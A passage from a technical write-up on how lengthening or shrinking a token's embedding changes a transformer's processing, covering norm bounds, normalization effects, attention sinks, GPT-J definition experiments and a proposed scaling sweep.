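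A shorter argument gives a tighter limit on the final angle. The final hidden state is the initial vector plus the sum of all the updates, and that sum has a norm of at most $S$. The angle is therefore at most $\arcsin(S/\|x^{(0)}\|)$, or 5.7 degrees at a norm of 500. Kim and colleagues' bound is looser because it also limits the total turning, including turns that later layers reverse. Their bound falls below 180 degrees only when the initial norm exceeds $1.5\,S$.

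Both limits describe the worst case, in which every sublayer produces its largest possible output and all the outputs point in the same direction. If the updates were at right angles to the embedding and to one another, 50 updates of norm 1 would add up to a vector of norm $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ rather than 50. The table compares the three calculations for 50 sublayers whose outputs have norm 1.

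| Initial norm | Bound of Kim and colleagues | Direct bound | Updates at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 82° |
| 10 | none | none | 35° |
| 100 | 90° | 30° | 4.0° |
| 500 | 10° | 5.7° | 0.8° |
| 5,000 | 0.9° | 0.6° | 0.1° |

Real updates are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly independent, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that a token can be nearly frozen at norms the theorem doesn't cover.

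### Ordinary embeddings are far below the bound's threshold

The theorem does not cover vectors shorter than $S$, and in most language models $S is very large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the largest values in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward sublayers. For a small number of tokens, usually the first one in the text, these sublayers add values in the thousands to a few coordinates. In a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained, the largest value was 3,818. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that one coordinate of the first token's hidden state reached 17,536 in its baseline model. An embedding of ordinary length contributes almost nothing to this value, so the norms of the updates at that position must add up to roughly 17,500 or more, and $S$ is at least as large. In such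 a model, an embedding of norm 1 would have to be multiplied by more than 17,500 for the theorem to apply.

The theorem also fails to account for the results that motivated it. In tests on tokens learned from pictures, Kim and colleagues found that overlong tokens did not freeze but turned by an average of 21 degrees per block, which adds up to 256 degrees over the 12 blocks of the smaller CLIP text encoders. Their bound limits this total, so if the bound applied to those tokens, it must have been at least 256 degrees. The overlong tokens did turn more slowly than tokens of ordinary length, as the turning formula predicts.

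Most tokens never receive the huge updates that make $S$ so large, so they should freeze at much smaller scale factors. As long as the hidden state stays close to the embedding's direction $v$, every sublayer receives nearly $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ at that position, so its output there hardly depends on $\alpha$. The angle between the embedding and the last hidden state is then approximately the length of the part of the summed sublayer outputs perpendicular to $v$, divided by $\alpha\|e\|$. Doubling a large scale factor should therefore halve the angle, which can be checked by plotting the angle against $\alpha$.

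Rounding can spoil such a plot. The configuration file of Qwen2.5-7B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, specifies bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. If a model stores its residual stream in this format, adding less than about 0.2 percent to an entry leaves it unchanged. An update of norm 1 is about 0.1 percent of an embedding lengthened to a norm of 800, so rounding would erase it in most coordinates. The token's vector would then barely change, for a reason unrelated to the geometry. Experiments with scale factors in the hundreds should therefore use 32-bit numbers.

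Even without any intervention, the residual stream's direction changes somewhat more slowly in later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 grows faster than the sublayer outputs, and that each layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network. They point out that training could enlarge the later layers' weights to compensate, but weight decay discourages this. Lengthening an embedding makes the stream large relative to the sublayer outputs from the first layer, a condition that tokens otherwise reach gradually. The stream's growth also limits the effect of small changes in embedding length. If 56 updates of norm 1 at right angles follow an embedding of norm 1, the final state lies 82 degrees from the embedding, and doubling the embedding reduces this only to 75 degrees.

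### Shrinking the vector

As an embedding in a rotary model gets shorter, $F_1$ increasingly dominates the sum $\alpha e + F_1$. In the turning formula, $\theta$ approaches $\phi$ as the norm of the hidden state approaches zero. With an update of norm 1 at right angles, an embedding of norm 0.1 turns by 84 degrees and one of norm 0.01 by 89.4 degrees. Shrinking the embedding further makes almost no difference, because it already contributes very little to the sum.

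In the limit, shrinking an embedding toward zero length (with $\epsilon$ at zero) has the same effect as deleting the skip connection around the first attention sublayer at that position. Lengthening it without bound has the same effect as deleting every sublayer's output at that position.

Shrinking a token's vector does not necessarily erase the token's identity, because $F_1$ is a weighted sum of value vectors that can include the token's own. How much survives depends on how strongly the token attends to itself in the first layer. According to Sun and colleagues, the first token in a text can attend only to itself, and periods and newlines also attend strongly to themselves in the early layers. These tokens should keep more of their identity than a word in mid-sentence that attends mainly to other words. Even then, the first feed-forward sublayer receives the output of the value and output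 matrices without the raw embedding that normally accompanies it, which is an input that training did not prepare it for.

In a model that adds position vectors, such as GPT-2, the first normalization layer receives $\alpha e + p$, where $\alpha$ is the scale factor, $e$ is the token embedding and $p$ is the position vector. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the layer's output approaches $\mathrm{Norm}(p)$. If $p$ is as long as $e$ and at right angles to it, a scale factor of 0.1 makes the token's component about a tenth as long as the normalized vector, so the first attention sublayer receives almost only position information. The same scale factor can therefore do much more damage in GPT-2 than in a rotary model, which doesn't add a position vector to the embedding.

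Eventually $\epsilon$ matters too. An embedding of norm $n$ comes out of RMSNorm at a fraction

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2 + d\,\epsilon}}$$

of its full size. The Hugging Face configuration file gives Qwen2.5-7B a width of 3,584 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, so $d\epsilon = 0.0036$. The model's average embedding has a norm of 0.80.

| Scale factor | Norm | Fraction of full normalized size |
|---|---|---|
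| 1 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

Halving an embedding therefore barely changes the output of the first normalization, but dividing it by 100 shrinks that output substantially. Qwen2.5-7B computes the query, key and value by multiplying the normalized embedding by the corresponding matrix and adding a learned bias vector. At a scale factor of 0.01, the part that depends on the token shrinks to 13 percent of its usual size while the bias stays the same, so very short embeddings produce nearly the same query, key and value for every token. In a model without these biases, the token's query and key shrink toward zero instead. Its attention scores then approach zero, and softmax spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to.

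Liu and colleagues counted tokens with input norms below $10^{-6}$ in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, and these are natural examples. They contribute nothing measurable to the first attention sublayer or to the sum in the residual stream. Two such tokens in the same place in a text should be interchangeable as inputs, even if one is a Telugu word fragment and the other an unused code. For a token in mid-sentence, $\epsilon$ keeps the normalized vector small only at the first normalization, because attention then adds the values of other tokens and brings the residual stream back to an ordinary length.

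### What other positions receive from a frozen token

Other positions have access to a frozen token only through its keys and values, which attention computes from the normalized copy of its hidden state. Normally, this copy changes from layer to layer. A token such as "bank" starts out ambiguous, and the early layers can add information from nearby words about rivers or loans. If the token is frozen, the layers still compute those updates, but the updates barely change the direction of the hidden state. Every layer then receives nearly the same normalized vector for "bank", apart from the layer's own learned gain. A later word that attends to "bank" in layer 20 therefore receives information about the token without its context.

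The frozen token does not produce longer keys or values, since its normalized copy has the usual length of $\sqrt d$. The residual argument alone therefore doesn't imply Kim and colleagues' explanation for images that omit parts of the prompt. They say an overlong token is so dominant that it overshadows style, background and other subjects. Other tokens could attend more or less to the frozen token, depending on how well their queries in the later layers match a key made from an unprocessed embedding. Li and colleagues argue that this match gets worse for image tokens. A safer prediction is that the frozen token's final state will lack information from the rest of the prompt, as will whatever other positions copy from it.

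Language models already contain tokens that behave as if frozen. After an early sublayer adds values in the thousands to some coordinates of the first token's hidden state, the next layers typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to those coordinates. Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of such tokens differ before this jump but have cosine similarities approaching 1 with one another afterward. Their keys also become nearly identical, and in many heads the queries of other tokens match this key well, so the first token receives a large share of the attention and is called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the first token's direction hardly depends on the text after the jump.

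These natural cases support the mechanism but differ from an inflated embedding in two ways. First, they all freeze in one shared direction, which the model has learned its attention patterns around, while an inflated embedding freezes in the direction of its own token. Second, late sublayers cancel the huge values before the output, but the model has no corresponding step that cancels an inflated "apple". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 sublayers, the huge values appear at sublayers 8 and 10 and disappear at 54 and 55.

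The first position is a poor place to test an inflated token. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention sublayers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This moves over 98 percent of the vocabulary toward the direction that triggers the huge feed-forward output. That output grows roughly with the square of the normalized vector's projection onto the trigger direction, so half the projection produces about a quarter of the output. The attention sublayers change a very long embedding's direction too little for it to reach the trigger direction. Inflating the first token may therefore prevent the attention sink from forming, which would disturb heads throughout the model for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. Placing the scaled token later in the text avoids this problem.

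### A frozen last token

A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. If the last token is frozen, the final normalization layer receives nearly $\alpha e$ and returns $\sqrt d\,(g \odot v)$, where $g$ is its gain. The logit of a candidate token with output row $w$ is then approximately

$$\sqrt d\; w\cdot(g\odot v).$$

This expression does not depend on the preceding text, so the prediction should be the same after "river bank" as after "savings bank". Once the token is frozen, lengthening its embedding further should not make the prediction more confident, because the expression does not contain $\alpha$.

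With tied matrices, $w$ is a row of the embedding table. If the gain is about equal in every coordinate, the logit is proportional to $\|w\|$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $v$. The last token's own row has a cosine of 1, so the model should tend to repeat that token. For example, with a width of 2,048, a gain of one and rows of norm 1, the token's own logit is 45, compared with 23 for a token at a cosine of 0.5 and zero for a token at right angles. A smaller gain would reduce these gaps, and an uneven one could change the order of the logits. A longer row at a small angle to $v$ could also have a higher logit than the token's own row.

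When the input and output matrices are separate, as in Qwen2.5-7B, a token's output row need not resemble its input row, so there is no general reason to expect the model to repeat the token. The calculation now multiplies the input embedding directly by the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers, which has only this path, can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. A frozen "San" might therefore still lead to "Francisco". In a deep model, however, training optimizes this path only in combination with all the layers, so its output on its own may be far from a sensible guess.

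### Post-norm and mixed designs

In a post-norm model the first sublayer receives the raw embedding, so multiplying an embedding by 10 multiplies its attention scores with other tokens by 10 and its score with itself by 100 (ignoring biases and added positions). Softmax then concentrates the token's attention on a single position, often its own. Its value vector is also 10 times longer, so it contributes 10 times as much to any other position that gives it the same attention weight as before. The pre-norm equations don't produce this dominance. As the embedding shrinks, the token's scores approach zero, its attention spreads evenly, and its own value contributes almost nothing to the output.

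The first normalization after the sum then removes the extra length. *GeoNorm* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes each post-norm sublayer as a step followed by a projection back onto a sphere. A lengthened token therefore starts the next step at the same radius as every other token. It may carry forward a wrong direction from the first sublayer, but later layers can change that direction at the usual rate.

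Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, express the contrast in one equation. They treat depth as continuous time and leave out the feed-forward sublayers. If $\theta_j$ is the direction of token $j$ and $A_j$ is the attention output for that token, then

$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = \frac{1}{s_j}\,\big(\text{the part of } A_j \text{ at right angles to } \theta_j\big),$$

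where $s_j$ is the token's norm in a pre-norm model and 1 in a post-norm model. For pre-norm, this is the turning formula in the limit of small updates.

Some recent models normalize the output of each sublayer before adding it to the residual stream. *Peri-LN* classifies Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as normalizing both the input and the output, but the formulas in Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, show OLMo 2 normalizing only the output. By those formulas, the first sublayer in OLMo 2 receives the raw embedding, whereas in Gemma 2 it receives a normalized vector, as in an ordinary pre-norm model. OLMo 2 also normalizes queries and keys before computing the attention scores, which removes the embedding's length from the attention weights but leaves it in the values. A token with a lengthened embedding should therefore receive the same share of attention in the first layer as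 before, but make up a larger part of that layer's attention output at other positions.

Both designs still add their updates to an unnormalized residual stream, so long vectors should freeze in them too. An experimenter can calculate an upper limit for $S$ from the weights, because an RMSNorm output is never longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest entry of its gain. This limit may be far lower than in a plain pre-norm model. When Sun and colleagues added output normalization to their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest value in the hidden states fell from 3,818 to 520. Smaller updates change a vector of a given length less, so the same scale factor could come closer to freezing a token in Gemma 2 than in Llama.

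## Scaling one token and asking the model to define it

The equations predict how far a longer or shorter embedding will turn, but not how much of the word's meaning survives. A direct test is to change the length of one word's embedding and have the model complete a sentence that defines the word. The nearest published experiments, on GPT-J, moved embeddings toward and away from the centroid instead of multiplying them by a scale factor, so they changed length and direction together. The published distances are precise enough to separate the two effects. Near the centroid, definitions fail because the direction changes. Length makes them fail only far from the centroid, at about 60 to 115 times the ordinary norm.

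### Designing the sweep

An experimenter could run the test in five steps:

1. Choose words that are single tokens and that the model defines correctly at their ordinary length. Tokenizers differ here. For Llama 2, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, could use only 54.5 percent of their 200 counting sentences, because the tokenizer split the key word in the others.
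2. Put the word in the middle of a fixed prompt, such as: A typical definition of "broccoli" is. This keeps it away from the first position, where the attention sink forms, and from the last, where a frozen embedding goes almost straight to the output.
3. Record the word's embedding $e$ as it enters the first layer, replace it with $\alpha e$, and leave all other inputs and weights alone.
4. Repeat this with scale factors spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Steps of $\sqrt2$ from 1/64 to 256 take 29 runs per word.
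5. Generate each definition at temperature zero, which means always taking the most probable next token. Any change in the text then comes from $\alpha$ and not from random sampling.

The text alone is a crude measure. The most probable token can stay the same while its probability falls from 90 to 40 percent, and then a tiny further change can replace it with another. It is therefore worth recording probabilities too. If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the definition at $\alpha = 1$, and $p_\alpha$ is the model's next-token distribution at scale factor $\alpha$, then

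$$L(\alpha) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\alpha(y_i \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

rises as the original definition becomes less probable, even while the generated text stays the same. A second measure compares the whole distribution over the first generated token with the original one:

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_w p_1(w)\log\frac{p_1(w)}{p_\alpha(w)} .$$

It is zero if nothing has changed.

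Two control runs make the results easier to interpret. The first leaves the quotation marks empty, which shows what the model produces when there is no word to define. If the scaled word gives the same output, information about the word is probably no longer reaching the output. The second inserts a random vector with the same norm as $\alpha e$.

Other prompts can supplement the request for a definition. Marro and colleagues check edited embeddings by asking the model to repeat the word. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a questionnaire in which language models report their associations with a word before and after an edit to its embedding. Those edits change the embedding's direction by moving words along scales such as foolish–wise, but the questionnaire would work for changes in length too.

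### What can go wrong

In a tied model, the replacement in step 3 has to happen after the lookup, because changing the table would also rescale the word's logit. At $\alpha = 50$, a logit of 2 becomes 100 and the model may repeat the word, while a logit of −2 becomes −100 and the word almost never appears in the output.

At large scale factors, the 16-bit format float16 rounds away small updates and can also overflow. It cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so normalizing in float16 overflows when an entry of 256 or more is squared. At a width of 4,096, typical entries reach that size when the vector's norm is about 16,000. Computing the normalization in 32 bits avoids the overflow.

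It also matters which point the experimenter moves the embedding away from. Write a token's embedding as $e = c + z$, where $c$ is the centroid and $z$ is what distinguishes the token from the average. The two kinds of sweep give

$$\text{from the origin: } \alpha c + \alpha z, \qquad\qquad \text{from the centroid: } c + \beta z .$$

Scaling an embedding keeps its direction. Moving it toward the centroid changes the proportions of the centroid $c$ and the embedding's offset from it, $z$, so the vector turns unless the centroid is at the origin. The difference is large in GPT-J, whose centroid is far from the origin. Halving an ordinary embedding gives a norm of about 1, but moving it halfway to the centroid gives a norm of about 1.8.

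### The GPT-J experiments

The GPT-J work began as a study of spelling. *Mapping the semantic void* describes an attempt to remove the first letter of "hatred" from its embedding by subtracting increasing multiples of a direction associated with the letter H. At small multiples, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike. Its definitions became circular at 20 and 30 times the basic step, and at 40 it produced "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Pushing embeddings in random directions had a similar effect.

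The author inserted vectors that belonged to no token into a prompt asking the model for a definition. The vectors lay in 100 random directions at each of 112 distances from the centroid. The distances ranged from 0.018 to 22,026, each about 13 percent larger than the last. The author then searched the definitions for keywords such as "member" and "small".

Close to the centroid, nearly every definition was about people who did or did not belong to a group. Between distances of about 2 and 200, small objects, holes, plants, animals and materials became common, and the definitions were most varied at about 5 to 10. Beyond about 500, most definitions were again about group membership. The post tentatively interprets these ranges as a crude "ontology" in which the model's concepts are arranged by distance from the centroid.

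The second post has more to say about ordinary words. mwatkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, chose ten words that GPT-J could define and drew a straight line from the centroid through each word's embedding. GPT-J then defined points along each line at temperature zero. There were ten steps from the centroid to the token, 50 from the token to a distance of 250, and five from there to 1,000, with extra points where the definition changed. These are the results for "broccoli", whose own embedding is 0.985 from the centroid:

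| Distance from centroid | GPT-J's definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0–0.197 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.296–0.502 | other definitions about membership of groups |
| 0.512–0.5256 | a member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.5258–0.532 | a garden vegetable |
| 0.542–0.788 | a member of the cabbage family |
| 0.887–0.996 | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9–94.2 | a vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
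| 99.1–123.6 | a vegetable with a long stem, then a plant of the *Brassica* genus |
| 128.5–145.396 | a small green vegetable with a pungent smell |
| 145.440–172.7 | a member of a group with shared beliefs and practices |
| 177.6–1,000 | a member of a group with a shared trait or interest |

The model defines the token as a vegetable over a 277-fold range of distances, with an abrupt change at both ends. At the outer edge, a 0.03 percent change in distance switches the definition from a vegetable to a person.

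The other nine words follow the same pattern. The limits below come from the full lists in *Mapping the semantic void II* and mark the nearest and farthest definitions that recognizably fit each word. Whether a definition fits is partly a matter of judgement.

| Word | Nearest fitting definition | Farthest fitting definition | What comes next, farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.487 | 200.9 | a person who lives in a particular place |
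| transistor | 0.558 | 126.4 | a member of a group of similar people |
| Laos | 0.615 | 118.4 | a member of the Communist Party of Laos |
| purple | 0.559 | 180.1 | a member of a group with a distinctive colour or pattern |
| radio | 0.575 | 177.3 | a person in authority |
| laundry | 0.643 | 129.1 | a piece of protective clothing |
| DNA | 0.500 | 145.5 | a thread, first of protein and then of silk |
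| thief | 0.517 | 200.8 | a member of a group with a common interest |
| trumpet | 0.472 | 226.7 | a member of a group with a common characteristic |

Some words lose their meaning in stages. The model defines "DNA" as "deoxyribonucleic acid" up to 115.6, then alternates between a molecule and a thread, and then describes only something long and thin until 189.0. Its definitions of "Laos" keep political associations until 200.1, well after it stops defining the word as a country. The model can therefore stop giving the correct definition before it switches abruptly to a generic one.

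### Separating length from direction

The norm and direction of every point on these lines follow from three measured distances. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and a typical token is about 1 from the centroid and about 2 from the origin. Since $1.718^2 + 1^2 \approx 1.99^2$, the line from the centroid to the token is at right angles to the centroid's own direction. A point at distance $r$ along the line therefore has

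$$\text{norm } \sqrt{1.718^2 + r^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{angle to the centroid } \arctan\frac{r}{1.718} .$$

A typical token is 30.2 degrees from the centroid's direction. The last column of the table gives the token-specific share, $r$ divided by the norm, which is the fraction of the vector's length along the direction that distinguishes this token from the average one. All values are calculated from these distances, not measured in the model.

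| Distance from centroid | Norm | Multiple of the token's norm | Turn from the token's direction | Token-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 30.2° | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 14.0° | 0.28 |
| 1 (the token) | 1.99 | 1 | 0° | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 2.7 | 40.8° | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 5.1 | 50.0° | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 58.8° | 1.00 |
| 250 | 250 | 126 | 59.4° | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 503 | 59.7° | 1.00 |

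The norm cannot explain the failures near the centroid. The ten words lose their meaning at distances of 0.47 to 0.64, where the norm is still 90 to 92 percent of normal. That is about 1.8, and GPT-J has real tokens with norms as low as 1.74. The token-specific share, however, falls from 0.50 to between 0.26 and 0.35. The inner half of each line therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of shrinking an embedding, because the norm never drops below 86 percent of normal.

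Moving outward turns the vector much farther. At a distance of 100, its norm is 50 times normal and it has turned by almost 59 degrees, yet GPT-J still produces a suitable or at least related definition for all ten words. For example, it defines "laundry" as a task usually done by someone else. The turn does little damage because it removes only the component that all tokens share. The centroid makes up less than 2 percent of the vector's length at this distance, and GPT-J can evidently define the words without it.

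The outer failures are the best evidence in these experiments that the norm itself has an effect. From 100 to 1,000, all ten words lose their meaning as the norm grows tenfold and the direction changes by less than one degree. That change in direction is unlikely to be the cause, since a turn of 59 degrees left most definitions intact. The farthest points at which a definition still fit had norms between 60 times normal, for "Laos", and 114 times normal, for "trumpet".

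The abruptness of the switch is less informative. Most definitions begin with "a", and the next token can be "person" or "small". As the embedding gets longer, the probabilities of these two tokens can change smoothly until one overtakes the other. The measures $L$ and $D$ would show whether anything inside the model changes suddenly at 145.4.

Rounding is another possible cause, depending on the number format. At a norm of 145, a typical entry of a GPT-J embedding is about 2.3, and an update of norm 1 changes each entry by about 0.016. For entries of that size, rounding errors are at most 0.001 in float16, which is too small to matter, but can reach 0.008 in bfloat16, half the change made by the update.

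GPT-J uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean entry and applies a learned gain, so the angles between the vectors its sublayers receive can differ somewhat from those in the table. This does not affect the norms.

### Moving sideways and between words

In a follow-up, the same author added random vectors to the ten words' embeddings, 100 for each norm, with norms from 0.1 to 4.6. Traces of the original definitions survived even at 4.6. The author then repeated the test but moved each result back to the token's original distance from the centroid. This time, almost no trace remained once the vector was more than 1 away from the token.

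The second version holds the norm nearly constant at 1.99, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles to the centroid. It therefore tests the effect of direction almost in isolation. A displacement of 1 turns the embedding by 29 degrees and reduces the token-specific share to 0.25, close to the share at which definitions fail as the embedding moves toward the centroid. This sideways turn does far more damage than the outward turn of 59 degrees because it replaces the token's distinctive component instead of isolating it.

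The share alone does not explain the results. In the first version, a random vector of norm 4.6 reduces the share to about 0.20, yet traces of the definition survive. The norm is then about 5, and the centroid accounts for 34 percent of it, compared with 86 percent in the second version. Either the greater norm or the smaller centroid component could explain why traces survive. Rescaling the same vectors from the origin to a norm of 2 would show which.

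An ordinary norm doesn't guarantee a meaningful definition either. In a further test, the model defined 1,000 random points at distances of 0.9 to 1.1 from the centroid, where about 95 percent of real tokens lie. Four generic themes accounted for 93.7 percent of the definitions, and group membership alone for 62.9 percent. The points have about the same norms as real tokens, but their distinctive components point in random directions.

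This also suggests why variety peaked at distances of 5 to 10 and not at 1. A random point at distance 1 is only 30 degrees from the centroid's direction, while one at 5 to 10 is 71 to 80 degrees away and only three to five times as long as a real token's embedding. At 5 to 10, the random direction can therefore affect the output, and the vector is not yet so long that its length interferes. In a comment on the first post, Jan Kulveit guessed instead that vectors at these distances may resemble concepts that usually take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander".

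mwatkins also moved in ten steps between all 45 pairs of the ten words. The definition usually switched about halfway, sometimes with a generic one in between. On the line from "transistor" to "purple", for example, the midpoint was a master of an art, craft or profession. Midpoints were about 0.7 from the centroid, which implies a norm of about 1.86, or 93 percent of normal, and a token-specific share of about 0.27 for each word. Again, both words have lost much of their share while the norm has barely changed.

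In other models, mixing two embeddings can change the norm much more. The midpoint of two vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$ is $\cos(\theta/2)$ times as long as either vector, or 0.71 times if they are at right angles. Marro and colleagues mixed "apples" and "bananas" in several models. Llama 3's answers described every mixture as a fruit and gave "green" as the most common colour of some intermediate mixtures. Repeating the experiment with all mixtures rescaled to the same norm would show whether the shorter length contributes to these answers.

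*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in direction with changes in length, though it alters the hidden states at all positions of a layer at once. For the smallest displacement, changing the vectors' directions increased the prediction loss by 0.368, 42.9 times as much as changing their lengths by the same distance. The ratio averaged 6.8 for displacements up to 5 and 1.69 for those of 10 or more. Length changes did more damage than direction changes on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, so length can matter a lot even where changing it barely affects the average prediction loss.

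### Readers' objections and the empty prompt

Several readers questioned whether distance from the centroid was a meaningful coordinate. Dmitry Vaintrob and a reader called leogao pointed out that random vectors form the same kind of thin shells. mwatkins accepted that training had not created the shells, but that does not explain the definitions.

Another reader, DaemonicSigil, argued that the centroid merely points toward regions where a language has many words of similar meaning. That explanation fits the outer parts of the lines, where GPT-J defines words well even though the centroid contributes very little.

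Joseph Miller objected that normalization makes distances in the raw space misleading. An observation in *Mapping the semantic void* supports this. GPT-J gave a generic definition for the origin but varied definitions for random points only 0.05 away. This difference is expected under normalization, because the zero vector has no direction, while the points around it lie in every direction. Points 0.05 from the centroid, by contrast, all lie within 1.7 degrees of the centroid's direction, and their definitions are nearly all alike.

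This result also shows that some information about direction survives at a fortieth of the ordinary norm. With a typical LayerNorm constant of $10^{-5}$, GPT-J's first normalization brings a vector of norm 0.05 to only about a quarter of full size. But this doesn't refute the centroid account, because points near the origin are also about 1.7 from the centroid, and random points at that distance give similarly varied definitions. Testing the same directions at several norms would distinguish the two explanations.

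In a comment on the second post, jacob_drori proposed the most detailed explanation of the outer failures, but had not checked any of it. In this account, an early attention head normally marks the word's position as the one to define, and a later head uses that mark to find the word and copy its information to the end of the prompt. If the embedding is very long, the mark becomes tiny after normalization, so the later head can't find the word and the model gives a definition with the word effectively absent. This is directional freezing applied to a particular task.

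At 50 times the ordinary norm, the mark's share of the normalized vector falls to a few percent of its usual value, yet GPT-J still defines most of the words correctly. If this proposal is right, either the later head needs only a very faint mark, or it can also find the word in another way, such as by its position in the prompt. Measuring the attention from later positions to the scaled word at each scale factor would show whether it drops at the point where the definition fails.

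mwatkins initially called this the best explanation so far but later doubted that normalization was important. An empty pair of quotation marks produced the same sort of generic definition, although the prompt contained only ordinary tokens. *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* extends the tests to sixteen models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral, with 50 random points at each distance. For the empty prompt, GPT-J's definition was a "member of a group of people who share a common characteristic", almost word for word what it had produced for very long vectors. The post concludes that the empty prompt rules out a central role for normalization.

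The empty-prompt and normalization explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. The empty prompt shows what a model writes when it has no word to define. Normalization may explain why a very long vector, or one near the centroid, has a similar effect to giving the model no word.

The author's tests of other prompts also suggest that the model gives a default answer rather than describing a concept stored near the centroid. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90 percent of definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become", and none referred to group membership. If that region of the embedding space represented group membership, changing the start of the prompt should not have removed it from the definitions.

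### What a sweep from the origin would add

No published study appears to have scaled single words from the origin in a current language model and recorded the model's definitions. Kim and colleagues ran a sweep from the origin in a text encoder, but they tested only the recovery of a token's position. A sweep that records definitions in a current model could fill two gaps left by the GPT-J results.

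Existing results don't show whether a model can still define a word when its embedding is very short. The lines through the centroid never reach low norms, and the random points near the origin were not words. The model might still define the word at a tenth of the ordinary norm if normalization and the token's attention to itself preserve enough information, but it might fail at a higher norm if the first layer's output replaces too much of the embedding. A sweep down to 1/64 would test both possibilities.

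The second is whether words fail at 60 to 115 times their norm if their direction is unchanged. Far out on the GPT-J lines, the vector consists almost entirely of the word's distinctive component. A word scaled from the origin also keeps its centroid component, which makes up 86 percent of its length, and its token-specific share is only 0.50. It may therefore fail at a smaller scale factor. Scaling both $e$ and $z$ to the same series of norms would show how much the centroid component matters.

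Defining a word out of context is also an easy test of directional freezing, because a frozen embedding still identifies the word. A better test would use an ambiguous word. For example, the prompt could mention a river bank and then ask what "bank" means in that sentence. If the layers can no longer add context to the lengthened embedding, the model should stop distinguishing the river meaning from the financial one at a lower scale factor than the one at which it stops defining "bank" at all. Measuring the probability of each meaning would be more useful here than generating a single definition.

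### Changing a token's duration instead

Marro and colleagues change how strongly a token counts without changing its embedding. They treat a sentence as a signal in time, in which each token normally lasts one unit. If $s_{tk}$ is the attention score between positions $t$ and $k$, $v_k$ is the value vector and $d_k$ is the token's duration, the output of an attention head becomes

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, e^{s_{tk}}\, v_k}{\sum_k d_k\, e^{s_{tk}}} .$$

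Setting every duration to 1 gives ordinary attention. In practice, the method adds $\log d_k$ to the token's attention scores and shifts the later tokens to close the gap.

If a token receives 20 percent of a head's attention, halving its duration reduces this to about 11 percent, and the same reweighting applies in every layer. Halving the token's embedding instead, in a pre-norm model with rotary positions, leaves the first layer's attention weights practically unchanged. Under the duration formula, two identical tokens of duration one half are also equivalent to one whole token, apart from their positions. This is not true of half-length embeddings, because normalization restores each one to full size.

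The results fit this interpretation. When a sentence contained "apple" four times and the durations of all four shrank together, Llama 3's answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Marro and colleagues repeated the test on 200 counting sentences in six models. For each sentence, they counted how many different numbers became the most probable answer as the duration changed, then divided by the number of repetitions in the sentence. A model that always gave the same count would have averaged 0.26. The observed average was 0.74, ranging from 0.47 for Mistral 7B to 0.92 for Llama 2 13B.

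In another test, they shortened the duration of one of the two numbers in an addition problem. As they shortened "13" in the sum of 24 and 13, Llama 2 changed the first digit of its answer from 3 to 2, as if it were adding a single-digit number. Across the models, answers of this kind became the most probable digits at some duration in 87 percent of valid cases. For Llama 3, the figure was only 26 percent. Its tokenizer represents a two-digit number as one token, so shortening the duration can't merge separate digits.

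The paper also reports that "scaling" a sentence, which means stretching the durations of all its tokens, changes a model's output considerably, while shifting all its positions by up to ten does not. This is evidence about attention weights and position spacing, but it does not measure sensitivity to the norm of the embeddings.

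## Rescaling tokens learned by gradient descent

In the GPT-J experiments, the experimenter chose how far to move each embedding, but gradient descent can also lengthen an embedding unintentionally. This happens in textual inversion, which teaches an image generator about a particular object, such as the user's dog, from a few photographs. The learned embeddings often have norms above 20, compared with an average of about 0.4 for the CLIP text encoder's own tokens. The resulting images tend to leave out parts of the prompt. Training the embedding at an ordinary norm makes the images follow the prompt better. Shortening it after training works less well, because its direction was learned for a much longer vector.

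Textual inversion adds one new token to the text encoder's vocabulary and places it in simple template sentences. The generator is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, guided by the text encoder's output. Training adds noise to the photographs and compares it with the noise that the model predicts. Kim and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal L(e) = \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(e))\big\|^2 ,$$

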